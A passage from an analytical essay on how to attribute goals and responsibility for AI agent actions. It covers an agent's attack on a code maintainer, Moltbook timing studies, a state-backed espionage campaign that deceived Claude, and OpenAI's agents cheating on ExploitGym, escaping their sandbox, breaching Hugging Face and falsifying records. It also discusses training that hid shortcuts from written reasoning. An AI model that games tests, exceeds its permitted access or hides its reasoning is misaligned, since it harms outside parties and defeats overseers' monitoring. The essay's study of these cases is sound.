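These classes mostly sort actions by whether the operator commanded them. An action in the third row could still serve the operator's goals, because the operator had asked for the scheduled checks and the blog. SOUL.md also influences the agent in every session without appearing as a new message, so a seemingly self-initiated attack might follow an instruction the operator wrote weeks earlier.

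The operator also may not have known everything in the transcript. With some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the final answer, not the reasoning or the details of tool use. A plan to attack Shambaugh could have been on the operator's disk for hours without the operator seeing it.

### Missing context and varying runs

Even with the whole disk, an investigator could not recover the model's exact input. OpenClaw assembles that input each time from the configuration, memory files and recent conversation, and Gruber and Hilgert found that it doesn't permanently store the result. SOUL.md may have changed between the attack and the examination. In long sessions, OpenClaw replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The runtime logs, which would help to detect tampering with the transcripts, are supposed to last only 24 hours, so most of those covering the attack were probably gone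 by the time Rathbun's operator came forward.

Repeating the events would not settle the matter either. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, keeping conditions the same as far as they could, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a note to a file it checks regularly. They attribute such differences to randomness in the model, small changes in the assembled input, and outside services that respond differently each time.

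This limits what a test of the line "Don't stand down" could prove. If two of a hundred copies attacked Shambaugh with the line and none did without it, the line might have raised the risk, but so small a difference could be chance. A much larger difference would show that the line made attacks more likely, but not that it caused this one. An aircraft investigator can often replay a fixed rule like the one in MCAS and get the same commands each time, whereas tests of an agent can at best estimate the probabilities of different actions.

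### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Unlike flight recorders and car logs, transcripts can contain text the model produced while working out what to do. If Rathbun had mentioned a maintainer's insult and then the instruction not to stand down in its reasoning before the attack, that reasoning would have linked the attack to the file. Gruber and Hilgert call such reasoning the closest available approximation to an agent's intent.

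The approximation is often incomplete. OpenClaw stores the reasoning that the model's provider sends back, but providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send only a summary and an encrypted version of the full text that investigators can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found one Gemini model's summaries detailed and useful, but they also cite research in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

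Training can make the problem worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that was meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally penalized its written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but this did not mean that the model took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

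An investigator should therefore give more weight to what the reasoning contains than to what it leaves out. If Rathbun's reasoning cited a message from the operator, the investigator could look for that message in the transcript. If it cited SOUL.md, the investigator could check the wording and run the agent without the file. The absence of any hostile plan would be much weaker evidence, especially if the model's training might have discouraged writing such plans down. Rathbun's operator switched between several models, so the weight of that evidence could depend on which one was running.

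The agent's public posts are even weaker evidence. "Fight back" was advice to the readers of a blog post, and people wrote angry posts about rejected code long before AI agents existed. A model can produce a convincing post of this kind without reporting why it acted. Even perfectly faithful reasoning would show only what led the agent to publish, not what the operator had hoped for when setting it up.

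### Rules for agent logs

Legal requirements to keep logs do not cover most cases like this. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. A hobbyist's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk. The requirements were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

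The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, also hosts a draft on audit trails for AI agents. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it, so it doesn't oblige anyone to keep a log.

For now, much depends on what the software records by default. OpenClaw's *Audit history* describes a log of when an agent ran and which tools it used. To protect privacy, the log leaves out prompts, message text and tool inputs, and queries return nothing older than 30 days. A separate feature can record who or what started a run, but it is off unless the operator turns it on. For Rathbun, the default log would have shown that the agent used a tool at the time of the attack, but not what it published or whether anyone had asked for it. *Audit history* also states that "absence of a row proves nothing", because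 crashes and full queues can lose entries, so an operator couldn't use a gap in the log to prove that no order was given.

Labels showing whether the operator or the agent had added each line of SOUL.md would have been more useful for establishing whose goal the attack served. OpenClaw's *Provenance* describes similar labels for the agent's memory, which mark each indexed piece as coming from the owner, the agent, the system or an untrusted source. The software uses these labels to keep untrusted material out of memory consolidation. But they don't stop a tool with the necessary access from writing directly to a file, which is one way an agent could change its own personality.

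## A social network of AI agents with hidden human prompting

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, spent some of its early days on Moltbook, a social network that opened on January 28, 2026. Moltbook resembles Reddit, except that every account officially belongs to an AI agent. People can read the site, but they are meant to take part only through agents they have set up, mostly with OpenClaw. By October 2026, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia had analyzed more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026).

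Within days of the launch, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, writing manifestos against humanity and inventing a secret language. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of nine days of activity, describes agents that "spontaneously develop" governance, economies and organized religion.

Others suspected that people were behind the most striking posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects their reasons. The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, with about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, concluded that attribution between humans and AI was "fundamentally ambiguous". Li thought the timing of posts could resolve much of the ambiguity.

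### Timing as a fingerprint

OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule called the heartbeat. The agent reads the site, decides whether to post, and goes idle until the next heartbeat. Li reasons that an agent left alone will therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells it to post something right now will break the rhythm. To measure this, Li uses the coefficient of variation (CoV):

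CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours, which gives each of them four gaps.

| Agent | Gaps (hours) | Average gap | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Second | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 | 5.20 | 1.30 |

The first agent's gaps differ from the average by 0, 1, 0 and −1. The squares average 0.5, and the square root is 0.71. The second agent's gaps differ by −3, −3, −3 and 9, so the squares average 27 and the square root is 5.20. Li would class the first agent as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

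Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks and left comments out of the calculation, because agents often comment in response to others. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors met Li's minimum of five posts.

| CoV | Li's reading | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Leaning autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Leaning human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

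An account that posts at completely random times has a CoV of about 1, so the accounts in the last row post in bursts. These bursts may or may not come from people.

### Other causes of an uneven rhythm

In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) accepts that very regular posting around the clock shows automation but argues that irregular posting is only weak evidence of a person. An agent may post off schedule because a mention woke it early or because the site rejected a request and it had to retry. It may miss a post because its owner's laptop shut down or the owner ran out of paid model use. It can also wake on time and choose not to post.

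Some of these can change Li's verdict on their own. Suppose an agent posts without any human prompting every half hour from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when its owner closes the laptop. Each day then has sixteen gaps of half an hour and one of 16 hours, which gives a CoV of 2.6. Li describes values above 2 as strongly suggestive of human prompting.

Skipped posts have a milder effect. An agent that wakes exactly on schedule and posts at a random fraction p of its heartbeats has a CoV of √(1 − p). Its CoV is below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three quarters of its heartbeats. An agent that posts at half of them has a CoV of 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group.

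The schedule is also uncertain. Li says that Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between checks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes instructions that tell agents to check every 30 minutes, and reports six changes to the site's instructions in 40 days. The length of the cycle doesn't affect the CoV, but a change partway through does. Ten four-hour gaps followed by ten half-hour gaps give a CoV of 0.78, even if the agent never misses a heartbeat.

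The same team looked at the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of the 40 days. By their measure, 99 were irregular, with a CoV of at least 0.7. Yet their typical gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the busiest agent had a median gap of 0.012 seconds over 58,995 actions, which is faster than any person could type. These figures include comments, so they don't directly contradict Li's, but they show that automated accounts can be highly irregular.

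### The shutdown as an experiment

Li had no accounts whose prompting was known, and first checked whether other signs of human involvement agreed with the timing. Neither promotional language and similar markers in the posts nor the characteristics of the owners' X accounts were significantly associated with irregular timing. Both associations were 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

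Li concludes that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That could be right, since a person can schedule advertisements or prompt a thoughtful essay at an odd hour. But the same result would appear if irregular timing had little to do with human involvement. Several groups of near-identical spam posts came entirely from irregular accounts, which favors Li's conclusion.

This leaves the shutdown as the main test. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and returned on February 3 with every agent's login token reset. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li infers that human-operated agents came back first, which would support the classification.

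The 36.9 percent doesn't match the 54.8 percent that Li reports for the same category, and Li doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier version, which covered ten days and included comments. Li says changing the period and excluding comments both raised the human-influenced share. The 87.7 percent for early returners is still well above 54.8 percent, but it may also come from the older calculation, so the real size of the gap is unknown.

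A bigger problem is that a person had to log every agent back in. An agent's early return shows that its owner noticed the outage quickly. Such owners may also prompt their agents more often, but an owner could watch an agent closely and never tell it what to post.

The outage would also have made regular agents look irregular. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has an average gap of 7.6 hours and a standard deviation of 11.5 hours. Its CoV is therefore 1.5, and Li would class it as human-influenced. Li removed gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the gaps caused by the outage. Agents that had posted before the outage and came back soon afterward would have such a gap in their records, while agents that joined later would not. At least part of the difference between the early returners and everyone else could therefore come from counting the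 outage as a gap between posts.

Li also gives two accounts of the restart that conflict, even though they cover different periods. In one, human-influenced agents returned first. In the other, the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2 percent before the shutdown to 47.9 percent during February 3–6, because agents on a heartbeat resumed "before human operators re-engaged".

The dates of the outage are unclear. Li's methods section says it started on January 31, which would make it 68 hours long, while the introduction says February 1, which fits the 44 hours. Either start date means the site was down for all of February 2, yet for that day Li counts 101 comments from four accounts and Lewis quotes a post. Li worked under extreme time pressure, relied heavily on AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

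### Where the viral posts began

Li traced six viral themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence that people started them, because Li could classify the first author for only four of the six. Since 15.3 percent of classifiable authors were in the autonomous group, four picked at random would all fall outside it about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

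Three of the four authors posted irregularly. The fourth, who wrote the first anti-human post, had a CoV of 0.88, which is in the unclear range. Li still attributes the anti-human theme to people because it fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of posts after the restart. But the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2 to 4.4 percent, and Li attributes that drop to a disruption of the site's own suggestions, which included the phrase. So a theme can evidently fade after a restart even if no person was behind it.

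The first post about consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which matches the title of a post by an agent called Dominus, "Error Correction is Everywhere". Li considers such sophisticated content consistent with careful human writing. Lewis found that on the night of the launch, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. Software was clearly publishing for the account, though a person may still have asked for the post on error correction.

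### Regular posts and human orders

Even a perfect test for prompting would show only whether someone had sent a new command, not whose goal the post served. An agent posting on a regular schedule can still be carrying out a person's detailed standing orders.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled agents to visit Moltbook every 20 minutes and gave them a seven-step list, starting with checking notifications and replying to comments. The people who wrote the list had decided what the agents would do on every visit. When a session hit a technical limit, the researchers restarted it by hand, which could make the timing irregular without changing the agent's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) applies the same reasoning to harmful posts, which need not reflect an agent's own aims because an operator can configure it to send spam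 or manipulate others.

The clearest use of timing in Li's study also involved spam. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of the comments in the first part of the data. Nearly all of their comments with usable dates were from February 5. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, although the comments were varied enough that Li also considers several operators possible. The timing is good evidence of coordinated software but not of autonomy, because the software was very probably serving a human goal.

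*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what 10,659 agents wrote with their owners' posts on X, using 43 features such as topics, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their owners on 37 of them. The correlations were weak, typically around 0.07, but they disappeared when the researchers paired agents with random owners.

Luo and colleagues then removed the 2,142 agents with a CoV above 1, using Li's cutoff, and 32 of the 37 features still matched. This is a weaker test than it seems, because about three quarters of the remaining agents had posted too little to have a CoV. A better comparison splits the 4,197 agents with enough posts into a more regular and a less regular half. The more regular half resembled their owners on 26 features, and the less regular half on 32. The difference is in the direction Li would predict, but the more regular agents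 clearly carried their owners' influence too.

Moltbook also influenced what agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until the site made it a step in the checklist they ran at each heartbeat. When Moltbook redesigned that checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. A post might therefore serve the site's aim of appearing active, regardless of what the agent or its operator wanted.

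Ideas can also spread from one person's configuration to agents that person has never heard of. Lewis traces the word *isnad*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to check a saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. An agent called AI-Noon, which worked for a Muslim household in Singapore and had religious teaching in its configuration, described the practice on Moltbook. Another agent, eudaemon_0, adopted the idea as a way to check whether software was safe. Lewis counts 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts that use the word, and 69 percent of them name neither agent. The household's configuration probably helped start the word's spread, but nobody in the household had to ask for any of those posts.

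### A hidden instruction behind any post

In March 2026, a largely overlapping team argued that nobody outside can settle the origin of a single post. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, give each post a hidden label:

z = 0 if the agent produced the post by itself

z = 1 if a person directed it

Outsiders see only X, which consists of the text, time, community, votes and replies. The claim is that X doesn't identify z when people can give agents any private instructions they like.

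Any post that an agent wrote by itself could also have come from its operator telling it in advance to write about that topic, in the style of that community, at around that time. In the extreme case, the operator could have dictated every word. The post would look the same and attract the same votes and replies, and outsiders would never see the instruction. Both values of z fit X, so X cannot show which is right.

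Zerhoudi and colleagues call this a conjecture and support it with this construction rather than a formal proof. It is hard to dispute given their assumption about private instructions. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that different combinations of goals and planning produce the same behavior.

The construction shows that any post by an independent agent could have come from a person's instruction, but it doesn't show the reverse, that any directed post could have come from an independent agent. So a post can sometimes be strong evidence that a person was involved, but it can't rule a person out. For example, a post that accidentally included its operator's order would be good evidence of direction, though an agent might also invent such an order. Zerhoudi and colleagues found private information, such as passwords or the operator's identity, in 26.8 percent of posts. They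 treat it as a possible sign of human direction and add that its absence proves nothing.

They allow two exceptions. The first is speed. If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted without one. A slow response could be prompted or unprompted, because agents can be slow too. On Moltbook, a tenth of first comments arrived within about six seconds of the post, which leaves almost no time for a person to read it and prompt a reply. The speed rules out a new command and makes it unlikely that anyone chose the exact words, but the goal could still be human, because the operator may have left a standing order to comment on everything.

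The other exception is disclosure. If platforms published the agents' system prompts, outsiders could partly resolve the question, but people can also influence agents through private messages or further training. In the Rathbun case, the operator published the personality file, and it still wasn't clear who had written its most combative lines.

### Groups of agents

Zerhoudi and colleagues think that groups can differ measurably even when nobody can classify the individual posts. They scored 46,872 agents on signals such as karma (the site's reputation score), a verified email address and a proven link to an owner, and compared the top 40 percent with the bottom 40 percent. The top group was less likely to post once and disappear, took part in more communities and varied its writing style more. Its posts averaged 2.71 upvotes, compared with 1.73 for the bottom group.

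These groups are based on how well the platform could validate an account, not on how much a person directed it, so the differences can't show which agents had more human direction. The upvote result is also not fully independent, since reputation scores like karma normally depend on upvotes.

The top group's timing was also considerably more irregular. Li would count that as a sign of human prompting, but Zerhoudi and colleagues describe it as posting "more spontaneously". Neither study has the records that would show which description is right.

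Li disagrees with Zerhoudi and colleagues less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Li classifies accounts, not single posts, and acknowledges that there were no verified examples of prompted and unprompted activity to work with and that the method can't distinguish malicious manipulation from harmless testing or artistic performance. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that timing can be partial evidence and that patterns across many agents can be informative. Both approaches allow conclusions about populations, but neither can show from the public record alone what an operator wanted from a particular post.

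### Possible and probable

A hidden instruction can be a possible explanation for a post without being a likely one. If a post would look exactly the same with and without an instruction, reading it doesn't change the odds that there was one, and those odds needn't be even. If operators dictate one in twenty routine posts about organizing files, someone who assumes that the agent wrote a typical one by itself will usually be right. For a post advertising a cryptocurrency that the operator launched an hour earlier, the starting odds would favor dictation.

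Timing can shift these odds. Suppose a quarter of accounts receive regular prompting, so the odds are 1 to 3, and irregular timing is twice as common among them as among the rest. An account with irregular timing then has odds of 2 to 3, or a 40 percent chance of being prompted. That is up from 25 percent, but probably nobody is prompting the account.

The difficulty is finding the right numbers. Li's 54.8 percent is the share of accounts that were irregular, which equals the share that people influenced only if the method's errors happen to cancel out. Suppose prompting makes 90 percent of accounts irregular, and 10 percent of unprompted accounts are irregular for other reasons. If s is the share of prompted accounts, then

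0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.548

and s is 56 percent, close to Li's figure. If laptops, outages and skipped posts make 40 percent of unprompted accounts irregular, the same calculation gives 30 percent.

An analyst could estimate how common prompting was without classifying every account correctly, but would first need to know how often the method makes each kind of error. The later studies by Lewis, by Luo and colleagues, and by the Passau team (*Form Without Function*) don't measure these error rates, because they too observed other people's agents. Li suggests controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents a person has prompted. Researchers could run several hundred agents, prompt half of them at the times people normally would, and count how many in each half have a CoV above 1.

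## Two computer intrusions carried out by AI agents

Outsiders on Moltbook could not see what operators had privately told their agents. But Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models broke into other organizations' computers, had records of what people had asked the models to do. People chose the targets of the 2025 intrusion and used AI to spy on them. The AI agents in the 2026 intrusion attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

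### An espionage campaign with human supervisors

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's announcement that November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), reports that the group targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

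People chose the targets. Claude then did most of the work and reported back at certain points, where a person decided whether to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In its announcement, Anthropic estimates that there were perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In a full report with the same title, it estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. The announcement makes the larger claim that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, not just of the tactical work.

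Anthropic bases the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of activity. At the peak, Claude made several requests per second, which is good evidence that no person was typing each one. But the percentage also depends on what we count. In one of the two examples for which the full report gives times, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the time in these examples is between about 1 and 14 percent. If we count requests instead, five human decisions among 5,000 requests would be 0.1 percent. People made all the decisions the report describes about whether to go ahead, so their share of those is 100 percent.

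The figure for tactical work also leaves out the framework that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building it was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which quotes him, reports at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back. The group also kept office hours and took weekends off, and since software can run at any time, the agents were probably waiting for people much of the time.

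Other experts doubted the estimate. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, complained that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa calls the operation "a hybrid model" and finds 90 percent hard to believe, partly because people had to correct Claude's mistakes. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, thinks many parts of the account are plausible but likely overstated. These critics judged the account without the logs, and Anthropic's report doesn't contain the data needed to check its figure.

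### The same steps for the opposite goal

Even an exact percentage would not show whose goal the campaign served. Suppose a security company had used the same framework to test its clients' defenses with their permission. Claude would have done the same share of the work, and people would have made the same number of decisions, but the goal would have been to protect the targets.

The attackers told Claude a similar story, that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and they split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. An analyst who took those prompts at face value would have inferred a defensive goal. So even a complete record of the command channel can contain a false account of what the person wants. The choice of targets was better evidence, and Klein said it matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.

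Even so, the operation is consistent with more than one human goal. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have built its own. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen, perhaps to send a message to Washington. Whether the goal was spying or sending a message, it belonged to the people running the operation.

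Some of Claude's actions served nobody's goal. It overstated findings and sometimes invented credentials, which made extra work for the attackers. These errors are part of the AI's contribution, but they are evidence about its planner rather than about anyone's objective.

### An attack that nobody ordered

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the break-in as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company could reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it didn't know which model the system used. It assumed that an attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

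Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face read the same 17,000 events differently because it now knew what task the operator had set.

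Delangue's statement was about OpenAI, and it leaves open what the agents were pursuing. In July, OpenAI said they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that most of the agents already had the answer they needed to submit, which they had obtained by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

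METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with help from a Redwood Research employee. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. The team relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Still, this motive also fits what agents told each other in the more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged.

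The agents' false belief affects the inference about their goals in the same way as the rider's belief about the bicycle motor. The agents already had what they needed to pass the test, so an investigator who assumed they knew how OpenAI scored it would have concluded that they wanted something more than a pass.

### Goals, means and side effects

Someone who speeds to catch a train has a final goal (catching it), chooses a means (driving fast) and accepts a side effect (the danger to pedestrians). The two intrusions differ in who contributed each of these.

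| Party | Final goal | Choice of means | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in 2025 | Stolen information, possibly also publicity | Chose the targets and approved the major steps | Harm to the targets was part of the plan |
| Claude in 2025 | Completing tasks that the attackers presented as defensive | Chose most of the technical steps | Had a false account of who might suffer |
| OpenAI in 2026 | Measuring what its models could do | Set the test and left some safeguards off | Accepted some risk, but perhaps not knowingly this one |
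| OpenAI's agents in 2026 | Mostly a passing score | Chose to attack Hugging Face | Some saw that the attack was out of bounds and went on; others refused |

The 2026 agents were pursuing an assigned task only in a loose sense. OpenAI wanted to learn how capable its models were, and a pass obtained by cheating would have been little use for measuring the skill it was testing. An agent that wants to solve a task and an agent that only wants a pass may behave identically while the task is solvable. If the task is impossible, the first should stop and report the problem, while the second has a reason to cheat. ExploitGym seems to have tested this difference by accident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident.

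Some agents stopped pursuing even a high score. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and others collected access and information for the group instead of working on their own tasks. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced it. OpenAI says this may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in the test. If so, the company has some causal responsibility for the choice of methods, even though they worked against its goal.

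The agents differed in how they treated the side effects. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then continued because it might lead to a solution. In a person, that would be strong evidence of knowingly accepting a risk. A second agent hesitated until another posted "GO", which it took as authorization although no person had given any. Others called the attack unethical and stayed out. About 700 agents took part, according to METR, so describing what "the AI" was willing to accept would hide their disagreement.

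### Legal intent as a tool

A court might not need to decide whether any of these agents had a mind. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intent in law has always been a tool for deciding when an agreement binds, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk, rather than a simple report of someone's mental state. In the contract case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed away his farm said he was joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Criminal courts infer intent from circumstances, and they convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew and intended.

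On this view, a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a principal, the person or company on whose behalf the system acts. The AI itself is never held responsible. Gervais and Nay would consider how much the system acts on its own initiative, how persistently it pursues an objective, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how hard its behavior is to explain, and how risky the setting is. The Hugging Face agents would rank high on initiative and persistence. Conduct that counts as intentional in a claim for damages may not count as intentional in a criminal trial.

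Gervais and Nay argue that in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs), an agent's independence usually exposes its principal to liability, because someone who delegates discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it. A German court took a related view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and rejected the defense that users could check for themselves. Attribution was easier in that case than in the Hugging Face attack, because Google had chosen to publish the summaries, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

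The comparison with employees also makes goals relevant again. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Gervais and Nay quote a standard statement of this rule, from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which covers assigned work and conduct under the employer's control. The same provision excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test, which suggests that they were acting within the scope, but a false pass was of no use to OpenAI. A court applying the rule by analogy might therefore have to ask what the agents were trying to achieve.

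Criminal law handles the espionage campaign more easily, because people wanted the crime and ordered it. Gervais and Nay mention the doctrine of the "innocent agent", under which someone who commits a crime through, say, a child is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. They suggest applying it to less capable AI used as an instrument. Claude fits that description poorly because it chose many of its own steps, but the attackers deceived it about the purpose of its work, and the doctrine is meant to cover that kind of deception.

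Nobody is known to have intended the attack on Hugging Face, which leaves what Gervais and Nay call a responsibility gap. Their main answer is the legal standard of recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under that standard, a prosecutor would ask what people knew when they decided to run the system rather than whether they wanted the harm.

### Foreseeable misbehavior

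Gervais and Nay believe that existing law can assign responsibility. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published by Just Security on December 2, sees fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to the law. Whether current law is adequate matters in practice because federal legislation is moving slowly and lawsuits are one of the main ways to seek redress in the near term (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

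The two positions are closer than they seem. Gervais and Nay concede that proving a specific act of negligence may be unrealistic when a system is opaque, and they suggest mandatory insurance or compensation funds. Attributing an agent's conduct to a company gives the victim someone to sue, but the victim must still prove fault where the law requires it.

OpenAI describes the incident as showing that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The lack of human direction is a weak defense, however, if the company could have foreseen such actions, because a developer that knows its agents may ignore their limits has a reason to build stronger ones. The strength of this objection depends on what OpenAI knew at the time.

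- Before the attack, an internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, made repairs and resumed testing. The leaders handling that response did not know how significant the agents' communication was.
- After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found the increase in cheating. It also concluded that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

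Only the first group of facts can show that OpenAI consciously disregarded a risk. The second could support a claim of negligence, if a reasonable developer would have looked sooner. Even the first group is difficult to use as proof, because the people who saw the warning signs were apparently not the ones who decided to resume testing. Gervais and Nay note that courts have sometimes combined the knowledge of several employees and attributed it to their company. A court that did so here could find that OpenAI knew enough in July, even if no single manager did.

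In a later test, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions. OpenAI had left some protections off to measure the models' full abilities. That is a plausible reason for removing restrictions but a weaker one for not monitoring the test, since an alert to staff need not make a model less capable. The claim about the missed alert calls for some caution, though, because it concerns the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, after studying the incident.

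Gervais and Nay argue that evidence of persistent behavior makes it harder for developers to plead ignorance. Their evidence is an experiment in which an agent had to build a piece of software despite repeated failures. In fifty trials, it never switched to a different objective. Claude Code ran the experiment and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. The result doesn't apply well to the Hugging Face agents, some of which did drift from their tasks. The incident is more relevant evidence, because any developer who has read OpenAI's account now knows that agents stuck on impossible tasks may attack outsiders.

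Anthropic could also foresee misuse, since it had found criminals using Claude for break-ins earlier in 2025 and expected such abilities to grow. But recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, and Anthropic argues that the same abilities are crucial for defense. It can also point to people who lied to get around its safeguards. OpenAI has no such outsiders to blame, because it trained the agents, set the test and decided how closely to watch them.

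## A chat or coding assistant and its user

After the two intrusions, investigators could compare what the agents did with what people had asked for. A chat or coding assistant's transcript allows the same comparison for everyday work, since it contains both parties' words in order. But the comparison depends on the person having had a goal before the conversation started. People often work out what they want as they talk, and the assistant may influence what they decide.

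Suppose a pottery teacher asks a coding assistant to repair the booking page on her website. The conversation has four steps.

| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher asks for a fix because the page sells the same place twice | She wanted the double bookings to stop | Whether she had other plans for the site |
| The assistant fixes the fault and suggests a monthly membership that renews automatically | The assistant was the first to mention a membership | Whether she had already thought of one |
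| The teacher likes the idea and asks for a membership at £40 a month | She gave the order and chose the price | Whether she would have wanted it unprompted, or will still want it next year |
| The assistant builds the membership page | The assistant did the work | Whose goal the page serves |

The transcript shows that the teacher was in command, because she told the assistant to add the membership after it mentioned the idea. But we can't tell from it whether she already wanted to sell memberships or only began to when the assistant mentioned them. Someone who saw only the finished website would miss the assistant's role and probably assume that she had set out to sell them.

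### Tracing an action to earlier text

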